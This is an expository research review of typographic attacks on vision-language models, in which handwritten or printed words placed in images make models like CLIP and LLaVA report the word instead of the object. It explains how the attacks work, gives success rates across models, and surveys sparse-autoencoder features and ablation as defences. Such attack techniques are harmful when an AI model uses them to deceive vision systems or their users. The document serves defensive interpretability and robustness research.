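# Text-reading features in vision-language models and their use against typographic attacks

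## How typographic attacks work and what a sparse autoencoder does

A typographic attack is misleading text placed in an image so that a vision-language model answers with the written word instead of the object shown. For example, someone sticks a note reading "taxi" next to a clock, and the model reports a taxi. The attacker needs only a pen and doesn't have to know how the model works internally. The problem has no obvious fix because the attack exploits the model's ability to read, which users need for invoices, street signs and screenshots.

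Some researchers try to defend against typographic attacks by finding the parts of a model's internal activity that carry written words and turning those parts down. They often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that splits the activity into separate features. Evaluating this research requires a basic understanding of SAEs and of CLIP, the model in which the problem was first found.

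### CLIP and its image encoder

OpenAI announced CLIP in January 2021. It consists of two networks: an image encoder, which turns a picture into a vector, and a text encoder, which turns a caption into a vector of the same length. Training uses images from the web together with their captions. The objective is contrastive, meaning that it pulls the two vectors of a matching pair together and pushes the vectors of mismatched pairs apart. Closeness here means cosine similarity,

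$$\mathrm{sim}(I,t)=\frac{\langle M_{\text{image}}(I),\,M_{\text{text}}(t)\rangle}{\lVert M_{\text{image}}(I)\rVert\,\lVert M_{\text{text}}(t)\rVert},$$

which is 1 when the vectors for image $I$ and text $t$ point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles, whatever their lengths.

CLIP can classify images with almost no extra work. The user writes each candidate class into a template such as "A photo of a tabby cat", encodes the captions, and picks the class whose caption vector is closest to the image's vector. This method, called zero-shot classification, needs no labelled examples of the classes. CLIP can only choose among the captions the user has supplied, which matters for the attacks.

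Most of the models that later researchers analyzed use a vision transformer as their image encoder. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) describes how this encoder works. It cuts the image into non-overlapping square patches and turns each into a vector called a patch token. It also adds a learned vector, the class token, which doesn't correspond to any part of the image. After the last layer, CLIP applies a linear projection to the class token and uses the result as its summary of the whole image.

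Between input and output the tokens pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention step and a small feed-forward network (MLP). Neither replaces a token's vector. Each adds its output to what is already there:

$$x^{(l)} = x^{(l-1)} + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}.$$

The residual stream is a running sum, so a researcher can isolate what one component added to it and then remove or replace that contribution.

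Attention is the only step that moves information from one token to another. Each layer has several attention heads that run in parallel. For token $i$, a head computes weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one over all tokens $j$, and outputs the weighted sum $o_i=\sum_j A_{ij}v_j$, where $v_j$ is a vector the head computes from token $j$. If the word "taxi" covers a few patches in the corner of a photograph, information about it can reach the class token only through heads that give those patches weight, either directly or by way of other patches.

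### From image vectors to answers in words

A generative vision-language model joins an image encoder to a language model, so that a user can ask about a picture and get an answer in prose. *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (Cheng, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) explains that LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 connect the two with a projection layer, which maps visual vectors into the space the language model uses for words. In one simple system of this kind, described in the *Supplemental Material for Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023), the encoder cuts an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches of 16 by 16 and produces a vector of 1,024 numbers for each. A linear layer trained on image captioning converts these vectors into 196 "soft prompts", which the language model GPT-J receives as though they were words.

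That system used an encoder trained without any text, but many better-known ones use CLIP. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) lists LLaVA, Qwen-VL and InternVL as examples. It also notes that generative models often have no dedicated class token and draw on all the patch tokens. This limits how far a remedy for CLIP carries over to them, because keeping a word out of the class token does not keep it from the language model.

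### Neurons that respond to a thing and to its name

The attack came from an attempt to understand CLIP. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined individual neurons in the image encoder, mostly in RN50x4, a mid-sized version that is a convolutional network rather than a transformer. One neuron fired for photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him, spiders, and an image of the word "spider". Another fired for piggy banks and dollar signs. The neurons resembled cells that neuroscientists had found in human patients, which respond to a particular person's photograph, drawing or written name.

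If an object and its written name activate the same neuron, the name should be able to substitute for the object. Goh and colleagues tested this by putting handwritten labels on household objects, and the labels often changed how CLIP classified them. The best-known picture from the work, reproduced by The Decoder, shows an apple with a handwritten note reading "iPod". CLIP classified the apple as an iPod.

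To measure success rates, the researchers automated the attack, printing a word at eight fixed places on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They counted an attack as successful when the attacker's class became the top prediction. "Trash" caused 95.4% of the images to be classified as waste containers, "shark" caused 62.2% to be classified as great white sharks, and "meow" caused 46.5% to be classified as Siamese cats. Each attack altered less than 9% of the pixels. These figures are for a linear classifier trained on CLIP's internal activity. It classified only 74.2% of the images correctly before any attack, so some of the successful attacks were on images it had already classified with low confidence. For example, the chihuahua photograph that was classified as a pizza with 83.7% confidence had been classified as a chihuahua with only 17.5% confidence before the attack.

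Goh and colleagues suggest that training on captioned web images produces such neurons because the image and text encoders have to match. Language models learn abstract topics, and the text encoder can keep these, on their account, only if the image encoder builds visual counterparts. Another reason is that the contrastive objective rewards the use of anything in the picture that helps to identify the caption, and a shop's name over its door or the title on a book cover helps a great deal. The objective doesn't require the encoder to distinguish a picture of a taxi from a picture of the word "taxi", because a caption containing that word fits both.

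Cheng and colleagues argue that the output of CLIP's encoder contains both the object and the text written on it, and that the ordinary list of class names forces a choice between them. The usual explanation is that the encoder attends to the text and loses the object. But when they gave CLIP fuller captions to choose from, such as an image of a cat "with the word 'dog' written on it", it distinguished the animal from the label. Fuller captions are of limited use as a defense, because whoever writes them must already suspect an attack. But if the encoder's output vector contains both the object and the word, removing the word and keeping the object is at least a coherent aim.

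### How vulnerable models are

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) is the largest set of real photographs for measuring the problem. Nine people took the 1,162 photographs with different phones, and each shows an object beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. The set covers 660 kinds of object and 206 attack words. Each photograph also has a version with a blank note and a version with the word digitally added back in a standard font. CLIP-type models choose between the object's name and the attack word by cosine similarity, while generative models get a question with the same two options. Random guessing would score 50%, so a score well below that means the model is favoring the attack word.

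In tests by Westerhoff and colleagues on 99 CLIP-type models, a handwritten word lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points, and a printed word by 36. The drop varied widely between models, as the selection below shows.

| Model | Blank note (%) | Handwritten attack word (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14-336 (OpenAI) | 99.2 | 33.9 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (trained on LAION-2B) | 98.5 | 74.7 |
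| LLaVA 1.6, 7B | 97.5 | 58.4 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13B | 98.9 | 58.0 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 99.0 | 84.9 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 97.2 | 58.1 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 99.1 | 52.0 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 97.4 | 81.7 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90B | 98.9 | 71.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4 | 84.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3 | 91.1 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 96.8 |

Training data strongly affects how vulnerable a model is to typographic attacks. The team behind OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, trained one architecture (ViT-B/16) on ten datasets, and accuracy under attack ranged from 68% to 92%. OpenAI's own model of that architecture scored 39.7%. A model trained on an unfiltered pool of image-text pairs from the web scored 88.7%, while one trained only on the pairs from that pool that OpenAI's CLIP had rated as good matches scored 71.2%. CLIP presumably gives higher ratings to pictures that display the words of their own captions.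 Several models trained on smaller datasets lost no accuracy when the words appeared (one went from 89.2% to 90.8%), probably because they had not learned to read well enough to be fooled. The effect of filtering and the results from smaller datasets both fit the explanation from captions.

For generative models, Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that a larger language model reduces the damage from typographic attacks. The evidence suggests this, but the results are mixed. LLaVA and Gemma both improve sharply at their largest size, but neither improves from its small to its middle size, and the 90-billion-parameter Llama does worse than the 34-billion-parameter LLaVA. The largest LLaVA also uses a language model from a different family than the 13B version, so size is not the only difference between them.

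All three LLaVA models use the encoder in the first row, which scores 33.9% by itself, yet the largest reaches 84.9%. The encoder's output evidently still contained information about the object. Westerhoff and colleagues also trained a small LLaVA on an encoder that had been much more robust when tested alone, but the resulting model scored lower on SCAM than the original, 45.5% against 54.7%. This result comes from one small language model without any tuning, but it suggests that making the encoder more robust may not make the whole system more robust.

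Prompting has had mixed results. Adding "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks" to the question made almost no difference in the SCAM tests. Cheng and colleagues used prompts that asked the model to describe the picture more fully, and they report that the average loss on their own dataset fell from 42 points to 14.

More recent measurements suggest that sticky notes are now too easy a test for the better models. *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) tested four undefended generative models on SCAM's real photographs and on a harder set, in which a vision-language model writes misleading text to suit each picture. Accuracy was 78.7% on SCAM's photographs and 4.5% on the harder set for InternVL3.5-8B, 89.7% and 17.1% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 92.9% and 11.3% for LLaVA-OneVision-8B, and 99.1% and 54.8% for GPT-4.1-mini.

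Lu and colleagues also tested which properties of the text cause the harm. On 600 attacked images, two models averaged 57.1% accuracy, against 88.9% on the same images without attack text. Blurring, rotating or fading the words, or changing their font or size, raised accuracy only to 64.6%. Changing or removing what the words said raised it to 86.6%, even though some of these edits left letters in the image. Most of the harm therefore comes from the meaning of the text rather than the mere presence of writing.

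GPT-4.1-mini dates from 2025, and stronger models have appeared since. In *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026) tested six newer closed models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on images that lay sharply outlined letters over softly shaded ones. People could read both layers. At full resolution, the models transcribed the sharp text nearly perfectly in most conditions but the soft text in at most 1% of images. Recent models can therefore still read one layer of an image and miss another that people see clearly. The study did not test whether the models could name objects under attack, so it leaves open how they would respond to a misleading label.

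### Why single neurons are a poor unit

Silencing the neurons that respond to writing might defend a model against typographic attacks, but it would also remove everything else those neurons do, and neurons often respond to more than one thing. Goh and colleagues checked a sample of 50 neurons and judged 76% interpretable, 18% polysemantic (responding to several unrelated things) and 6% not interpretable so far. The neuron behind the "trash" attack responds to both waste containers and necklaces, and another responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and people called Philip.

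Concepts can also lack a neuron of their own. When OpenAI announced the results, it noted that CLIP could often identify photographs taken in San Francisco, although the team had found no San Francisco neuron. The team suspected that the knowledge lay in a direction, which is a particular combination of many neurons, or in something more complicated. A network that stores concepts as directions can hold more concepts than it has neurons, but the directions overlap somewhat. Directions are therefore the natural unit to look for.

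### What a sparse autoencoder does

An SAE is a way of finding such directions without deciding in advance what they should mean. It takes an activation vector $x$, for instance the residual stream of one token at one layer, and rewrites it as

$$x=\sum_{j} f_j(x)\,n_j + b + \varepsilon(x).$$

Each $n_j$ is a decoder direction of length one and is the same for every image. The activation $f_j(x)$ measures how strongly feature $j$ fires on the input $x$. The vector $b$ is a constant bias, and $\varepsilon(x)$ is the reconstruction error, the part of $x$ that the dictionary does not capture. An encoder computes the activations as $f(x)=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}})$, where $\sigma$ sets most entries to zero.

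In an invented example, a patch covers part of the note reading "taxi". A good dictionary might represent the patch's vector as 4 times a direction for handwriting on paper, plus 2.5 times a direction for the word "taxi", plus 1 times a direction for the colour yellow, plus bias and error, with the thousands of other features at zero. Without the dictionary, the vector would be a list of several hundred numbers, nearly all non-zero and few meaningful alone.

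Two demands shape the training. The reconstruction must be close to the original, and few features may be active at once. The classic loss adds the two together:

$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\sum_j \lvert f_j(x)\rvert,$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction without the error term. The second part is the L1 penalty, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between accuracy and sparsity. Since the penalty charges for the size of an activation as well as for its presence, it also tends to make the surviving activations too small. A top-k SAE avoids this by keeping the $k$ largest activations for each input and setting the rest to zero, which fixes the number of active features directly and makes the penalty unnecessary. The choice of $k$ is then up to the researcher. A transcoder, a relative of the SAE, has the same sparse features but predicts a component's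 output from its input.

The SAE training loss does not require features to be understandable to people. Researchers hope that sparsity will make them so, but they have to inspect each feature to justify its label. Joseph and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream of CLIP ViT-B/32 and used them, among other things, to defend the model against typographic attacks. They state that a feature can still push the model equally towards ideas as distant as "carrot" and "organization".

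Their comparison with neurons nevertheless favours the SAE. They turned single units up to a high value and recorded which words, from a vocabulary of about 5,000, this could steer CLIP's output towards. When they tested equal fractions of the neurons and features in one late layer, neurons reached about 50 words (1%) and features about 550 (11%). Roughly 10 to 15% of the units were steerable in both cases. Most of the SAE's advantage therefore seems to come from the size of its dictionary, since a feature is no more likely to be steerable than a neuron. Someone who wants to switch off text reading and leave the rest of the model alone needs more units to adjust, with narrower effects.

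### The test sets

Research on defences often uses three collections of attacked photographs. RTA-100 has 1,000 images, covering 100 kinds of object and 100 attack words. The "Disentangling" set of Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau covers 20 objects and 8 attack words, and has 171 images by the usual count, though Westerhoff and colleagues list 180. PAINT, named after a method for patching models, has 110 images.

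*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives baselines from five undefended CLIP models, which averaged 55.1% on RTA-100, 45.6% on Disentangling and 55.1% on PAINT. The small sets call for some caution. One photograph in PAINT accounts for almost one percentage point, so a two-point difference between defences there reflects about two photographs.

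These sets measure whether a model still names the object. OCRBench tests whether it can still read, using tasks in text recognition, questions about text in everyday scenes, and document understanding. RIO-Bench, a more recent benchmark, has questions about images with distracting text.

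## What text-reading features respond to

Vision encoders appear to contain some features that respond to a specific written word, such as "taxi", and others that respond to writing in general. Switching off the "taxi" feature would block an attack that uses that word and leave the rest of the model's reading intact, but someone would have to know the word in advance. A general writing feature would cover any word, but switching it off would also make the model worse at reading invoices and street signs. It is hard to tell which kind a given feature is, partly because the usual tools for labelling features rely on CLIP, which itself confuses written words with the things they name.

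### Labels, watermarks and keyboard keys

Liu and colleagues give the fullest catalogue of text-reading features in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*. They trained transcoders on the late attention layers of five CLIP encoders, using unlabelled ImageNet photographs. Each attention head has its own dictionary, so every feature belongs to one head. They scored each feature from 0 to 1 by how strongly it responds to patches with text compared with other patches.

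In CLIP ViT-B/16, the two highest-scoring features inside the text-reading heads reached 0.92. The images that activate them most show product labels, lettering on books, stock-photo watermarks and engraved plaques. These images have little in common apart from the writing, and heatmaps of what activates the features highlight the letters. Features at the low end of the scale, with scores of 0.07 and 0.08, respond to coherent groups of objects. The largest of the five encoders has text-reading features that score up to 0.99. Liu and colleagues chose these examples from the extremes of a ranking, so the examples show that such features exist but not how common they are.

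The same method found similar features in the vision encoders of three generative models, Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3. The images that activate these features most strongly include signs, advertisements, menus and an out-of-order notice on a touch screen. One feature in InternVL3.5 fires on typewriter keys, computer keys, letters engraved on a bottle and letters stamped into metal. These images share the look of characters set into a surface, but they are unlikely to share a word, since most keys carry a single character.

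Other features are much narrower. Liu and colleagues show a cluster that groups the words "Tamron" and "Tabor", which look alike but have no obvious connection in meaning. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, trained SAEs on CLIP and found a feature for the round shape shared by the letter O and the digit 0, as well as features for image captions, watermarks and car logos. Joseph and colleagues show an SAE feature whose top images are all typographic, while the single neurons they compare it with respond to a mix of unrelated subjects.

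### Particular words or any script

Ordinary photographs are a poor test of whether a feature is tied to one word. ImageNet seldom repeats a word often enough to fill a feature's top ten images, so even a feature for "sale" would show a mix of different words. Liu and colleagues therefore printed words from a list of 100 onto 2,500 images and checked again which images most activated each text-firing feature. In layer 11 of ViT-B/16, 69% of these features had the same word on at least half of their top ten images. In the late layers of the larger ViT-H/14, the share ranged from 49% to 78%.

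If the words were spread evenly and a feature fired regardless of which word appeared, the probability that any one word would fill five of its top ten places by chance would be about 1 in 400,000. Most text-firing features in these layers are therefore selective for particular words, or at least for particular strings of letters. The remaining 31% in ViT-B/16 may respond to writing in general, though some could respond to single letters or to fragments that several words share.

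A second experiment seems to support the opposite conclusion. Liu and colleagues shrank each photograph slightly, added a strip along one edge, and filled the strip with either real words or scrambled glyphs, which look like writing but can't be read. They then ranked the attention heads by how strongly the text affected each head's features. The rankings for real words and scrambled glyphs were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.978 on ViT-B/16 and 0.794 on ViT-H/14, so the heads evidently don't need the text to be readable.

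Both results can be true because the first counts features and the second compares heads. A head's score is an average of how its features respond to text, regardless of which text it is. For example, a hypothetical head might have one feature for "sale", another for "Canon" and a third for strings that begin with "Ta". Almost any text, including nonsense, will activate some feature in that head, so the head ranks as text-reading in both conditions even though the letters determine which feature activates.

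A failed experiment supports this account. Liu and colleagues tried to locate the text in an image using a single direction per head, the average of the head's text-related directions. This did little better than chance at best, with AUC values between 0.37 and 0.65 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), while separate probes for individual features reached 0.74 to 0.92. A strong signal for "writing" shared by all the features should have survived the averaging, but the differences between words largely cancelled it out. Zeroing one general feature is therefore unlikely to stop such a head from responding to text. That requires zeroing many features or intervening on the whole head, as Liu and colleagues do in their defence.

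The correlation of 0.978 probably overstates how specifically the heads in ViT-B/16 respond to script. Liu and colleagues also filled the strip with a solid colour or left it blank, and tested how well each resulting ranking predicted a head's importance under attack, measured by how much object accuracy recovered when that head alone was switched off. On ViT-B/16, the solid and blank strips predicted importance about as well as real words did, with correlations of about 0.55 and 0.57, so some of its "text-reading" heads may be attending to borders. On ViT-H/14, overlays without text reached at most 0.175, while real and scrambled text reached 0.35 to 0.39. The correlation of 0.794 for ViT-H/14 is therefore better evidence of sensitivity to script than the higher one for ViT-B/16.

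None of this shows that a word-selective feature represents the word's meaning. It might respond only to the letter shapes, as the pairing of "Tamron" with "Tabor" suggests. In *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022) found signs of both in CLIP's image encoder as a whole. The encoder matches pictures of words with photographs of the scenes they describe, which requires something like meaning, but it is also good at matching nonsense words, which have no meaning. The researchers concluded that CLIP processes letters separately from their meaning, and they built projections that keep or remove the ability to spell. If they are right, a feature could carry the spelling of "taxi", the idea of a taxi, or a mixture, and zeroing it would have a different effect in each case.

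### How a word feature can pass for an object feature

Nobody can inspect tens of thousands of features by eye, so researchers sort them with automatic scores. A common one is the Clarity Score, which measures how similar a feature's top images are to one another. If $e_1,\dots,e_N$ are the vectors that an image encoder, usually a CLIP model, gives to the $N$ images that most activate feature $c$, then

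$$\mathrm{CS}(c)=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\frac{\langle e_i,e_j\rangle}{\lVert e_i\rVert\,\lVert e_j\rVert},$$

which is the average cosine similarity over all pairs. A feature for Siamese cats scores high because its top images are all of Siamese cats. A feature for watermarks scores low because watermarks appear on pictures of everything. Among the ViT-B/16 examples, the two text-reading features score 0.23 and 0.27, and the two object features 0.70 and 0.72. A low Clarity Score therefore looks like a cheap way to find text-reading features without any labels.

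The Clarity Score is misleading when a feature's top images all contain the same word. CLIP places a picture of the word "apple" near pictures of apples, so ten unrelated photographs with "apple" printed on them will also lie near one another. This raises the Clarity Score, and a feature that responds to the word looks like one that responds to the fruit. In their 100-word experiment, Liu and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.90 between a feature's Clarity Score and how much a single word dominated its top images.

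Automatic names have the same weakness. Dreyer and colleagues name a feature by averaging the vectors of its top images into $\bar e_j$ and comparing the average with the vector $t$ of every label on a list:

$$s_j(t)=\cos(\bar e_j,t)-\cos(\bar e_j,t_{\text{empty}}).$$

The second term subtracts the similarity to an empty caption, and the label with the highest score becomes the feature's name. The vectors come from MobileCLIP-S2, another CLIP-type model. A feature for the printed word "apple" and a feature for the fruit could therefore both be named "apple". Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguous language and spurious correlations may affect their naming model too.

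A feature's name can be correct but incomplete. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) describes a version of CLIP with built-in sparse features and names them after the words that activate them most strongly, from a vocabulary of 98,619. The top images for its "dog" and "cat" features include realistic photographs, abstract logos and written text. These features respond to both the word and the animal, much like the Spider-Man neuron from 2021. Zeroing the "dog" feature to block the written word would therefore also weaken the model's response to dogs.

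One remedy for the inflated similarity scores is to use an encoder trained without captions. Liu and colleagues kept each feature's top images but computed the similarities with DINOv2, a vision model trained without language. Sharing a printed word should not by itself make two photographs similar under DINOv2. They ranked attention heads by the average Clarity Score of their features and compared each ranking with how much object accuracy recovered when they switched off each head alone. The table gives the rank correlations for six versions of the same 2,500 images.

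| Overlay on the scoring images | CLIP similarity, ViT-B/16 | CLIP similarity, ViT-H/14 | DINOv2 similarity, ViT-B/16 | DINOv2 similarity, ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| One repeated word | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| Five words | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| 100 words | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Scrambled glyphs | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Shapes without text | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.18 |

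With five words, the CLIP-based ranking becomes useless on ViT-H/14 and nearly useless on ViT-B/16, while the DINOv2-based ranking holds up. The features and their top images are identical in both cases, so the failure comes from the measurement. Scrambled glyphs give CLIP no meaning to cluster by, and its ranking stays useful with them, which fits this explanation. But on images with no overlay, CLIP gives the more accurate ranking for both encoders, and all the correlations for ViT-H/14 are modest. An attacker can't easily exploit the weakness, because whoever scores the features also chooses the images. It matters more to a researcher who scores features on a dataset full of repeated text, such as a collection of typographic attacks.

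### From firing to changing the prediction

A feature could activate on every watermark and still not affect CLIP's prediction. To measure features' influence, Dreyer and colleagues trained top-k SAEs with 30,000 features, at most 64 of them active at once, on the class token after the last transformer block. CLIP computes its summary of the image from this vector, so few computations separate the features from the prediction.

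They define a feature's contribution as the drop in similarity $y$ between the image and a caption $t$ when the feature's activation goes to zero. Zeroing every feature on every image would be slow, so they estimate the drop from the slope:

$$R_j = y - y\big|_{f_j=0}\;\approx\; f_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial f_j}.$$

This is activation times gradient. A feature gets a high score if it is strongly active and the similarity is sensitive to it. Apart from a small bias term in the final normalization step, the slope has an explicit form:

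$$R_j \approx f_j\,c_j\,\bigl(\cos(u_j,t)-y\cos(u_j,z)\bigr).$$

Here $u_j$ is the feature's decoder direction after CLIP's final normalization and projection, $z$ is the vector for the whole image, and $c_j$ is a positive scaling factor. The first cosine measures how closely the feature's direction matches the caption's. The second term corrects for how much of the feature's direction the image vector already contains, since adding more of a direction to a vector that mostly points that way barely turns it. For example, with the invented values $f_j=4$, $c_j=0.05$, $\cos(u_j,t)=0.3$, $y=0.25$ and $\cos(u_j,z)=0.4$, the contribution is $4\times0.05\times(0.3-0.1)=0.04$. Removing the feature would lower the similarity from 0.25 to about 0.21.

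Dreyer and colleagues checked the estimates by zeroing features in order of their scores. A feature's activation was a poor guide to its influence. In the two larger encoders, a highly active feature sometimes contributed nothing to the match with the correct class or made it worse. A long list of features that activate on text would therefore include some that make no difference to an attack.

To find features that mislead CLIP, they looked for contributions that were unusually large. For each ImageNet class, they took about 200 images and recorded the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of every feature's contribution to the match with the class name. They then turned to images of other things that CLIP nevertheless matched strongly with that name. On these they computed

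$$z=\frac{R_j-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

and flagged features with a z-score above 3. For example, suppose that CLIP matches a photograph of a printed crate with "Granny Smith". If a feature for the printing contributes far more here than it does on photographs of real apples, the method flags it, and a person then looks at the images.

This search on ViT-B/16 produced over 220 failure cases of four kinds. Dreyer and colleagues tested whether better captions would help. They measured this with the AUC, here the probability that a true image of the class scores higher than a misleading one. For the template captions, they averaged the vectors for the bare class name, "a ..." and "an image of a ...". For the longer description, they used ImageNet's full class name, including any synonyms.

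| Kind of failure | Cases | Change in AUC with templates | With longer description | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words with several meanings ("crane") | 76 | +0.020 | +0.135 | +0.151 |
| Compound nouns ("Egyptian cat") | 78 | −0.001 | +0.060 | +0.055 |
| Text in the image | 21 | +0.063 | +0.068 | +0.117 |
| Spurious visual cues | 57 | −0.002 | −0.001 | −0.005 |

Text accounts for about 9% of the cases, in a collection of photographs not designed as attacks. Templates helped more with text than with any other kind of failure, but with only 21 cases, the gain of 0.063 (standard error 0.033) is less than two standard errors from zero. The gain from both changes together is clearer. Dreyer and colleagues suspect that a longer caption dilutes the effect of a short printed word because the word makes up a smaller part of the caption. Adding "an image of a" may also move the caption's vector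 away from pictures of words and towards pictures of things. Their data can't separate these explanations.

Linear classifiers trained directly on CLIP's image vectors handled the misleading text better than caption matching did. The vectors must therefore still contain information that separates a real apple from the printed word "apple". This agrees with Cheng and colleagues' finding that the encoder's output contains both the object and the word.

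The features for captions, watermarks and O-shapes come from a different search, in which Dreyer and colleagues selected strongly active features in ViT-L/14 that matched none of the roughly 21,000 ImageNet category names well. They used activation as a proxy for influence, so these examples show what CLIP represents but not that it relies on these features for any particular answer. Both searches also cover only the last layer, and a word may have caused an error earlier, in the layers that determine what information reaches the class token.

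### How far the features can be trusted

All of this assumes that SAE features correspond to something real in the encoder. There is decent evidence that they are better than the alternatives. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, built a benchmark from a large user study and found that SAEs make units in CLIP much more likely to respond to only one thing. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, searched DINOv2 for features that fire on all the members of a category, such as whales or woodwind instruments, and nothing else. Of 491,520 SAE features, 479 covered more than 99% of their category, or about one in a thousand, compared with 6 of the same number of random directions and none of the encoder's own units. Many useful features, including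 one for watermarks, wouldn't correspond to an ImageNet category.

The advantage over single neurons can also be small. Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Multi-Faceted Monosemanticity in Multimodal Representations*, measured how much more alike a unit's top images are than random images, using a vision transformer trained on ImageNet instead of CLIP. CLIP's own output dimensions scored 0.113 and the SAE features 0.120. (Yan and colleagues also describe "text-dominant" features, but they mean features that captions activate more than images do, which is a different matter from text printed in a picture.)

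More recent results cast doubt on whether the usual scores measure interpretability. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus et al., 2026) compared 27 combinations of SAE, encoder and dataset. The SAEs reconstructed their inputs well, but the scores meant to indicate interpretability mostly did not correlate with one another. One of the scores was new and relies on captions. A captioning model describes each part of an image, a language model uses the captions to guess what a feature responds to, and the score is the correlation between the activations predicted from that guess and the real ones. This score correlated moderately with human judgments (0.62), but the comparison used only 14 images and two features, so the true correlation could lie anywhere between 0.13 and 0.87. The score may also underrate text-reading features, because its prompt asks the captioning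 model for textures, shapes and colours. A caption might therefore leave out what the writing says, which would make a good word feature look uninterpretable.

A good score for interpretability or for editing a model's behaviour doesn't prove that training an SAE found the right directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on language models while holding part of each SAE at or near its random starting values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 for editing, against 0.72. In a separate simulation with 3,200 known features, some common and some rare, three of four types of SAE recovered only 7 to 9% of the features while explaining 71% of the variance. The top-k type, which Liu and Dreyer and their colleagues used, recovered the most, 43%. All four types recovered mainly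 the most frequent features.

This bias towards frequent concepts could matter a good deal for defences. Liu, Dreyer and their colleagues trained their dictionaries on ImageNet, where any particular printed word is rare. A dictionary may well have a feature for watermarks, which are common, but none for the word an attacker chooses. Nobody has shown this for printed words in CLIP, but it follows if the simulation resembles real encoders.

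In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) offer a better kind of test. They generated pairs of images that differ in only one attribute, such as whether a bird's belly is plain or striped, and checked whether the features matched to that attribute switched on and off with it. Of the measures they compared, only this one and their procedure for matching features to human annotations reliably distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones. They also found that very large dictionaries can respond less reliably to such changes, and recommend moderate sizes. Pach and colleagues had found that wider dictionaries help, but the two results may be compatible. Pach and colleagues' score depends on how similar a feature's top images are, and these can be very similar even if the feature doesn't respond to the attribute they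 seem to share.

Klotz and colleagues also list known problems with SAEs, of which feature absorption is especially troublesome here. In feature absorption, a general feature fails to activate in cases that more specialised features have taken over. A feature for writing in general might not activate on words that have their own features. Zeroing it would then appear to work on most text but fail on common words.

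The location where a feature fires can also be misleading. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) reports features that aren't confined to one place in the image, and warns that the most active images or patches may not explain them. By the late layers, attention has mixed information between patches, so a feature might fire on a patch of blank wall because of a word elsewhere in the image. Zeroing features only on the patches that visibly contain text could miss that activation.

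Text-reading features are easier to test than most others. Klotz and colleagues had to generate synthetic birds to change one attribute at a time, whereas anyone can print a word on a photograph and leave the rest nearly unchanged. The experiments with 100 words and with scrambled glyphs manipulate images in this way, so they are stronger evidence than a gallery of top images. They would be stronger still with an untrained dictionary as a control. If a head's output already groups images by the word printed on them, even a random direction might have a single word on half of its top ten images, and the 69% would then describe the head more than the features.

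## How ablating or clamping a feature changes the model's output

To find out what a feature does, a researcher has to change the feature's activation while keeping the image the same. Ablation sets the activation to zero, and clamping holds it at a chosen value, whatever the image.

### The procedure

Let $h$ be the activation vector of one token at one layer, with feature activations $f_j$ and decoder directions $d_j$.

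1. Run the model on the image up to the chosen layer, and pass $h$ through the SAE's encoder to obtain the activations $f_j$.
2. Choose a set $S$ of features and a target value $c_j$ for each of them.
3. Write the change back into the model by replacing $h$ with $h'$.
4. Run the remaining layers on $h'$ and compare the answer with the original one.

The third step uses the formula

$$h' = h + \sum_{j\in S}(c_j - f_j)\,d_j .$$

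Ablation is the case $c_j = 0$, which subtracts $f_j d_j$ for each chosen feature. The model's weights stay the same throughout.

Ablating a feature that is inactive on an image changes nothing, but clamping it can. For example, clamping a text-reading feature to 0.5 weakens the text signal on an attacked image where the feature fires at 4, but adds a false text signal on a photograph without any writing, where the feature would otherwise be at 0. A cap avoids this by lowering the feature only when it exceeds the limit, so that $c_j=\min(f_j, 0.5)$, where $f_j$ is the original activation and $c_j$ is the capped one.

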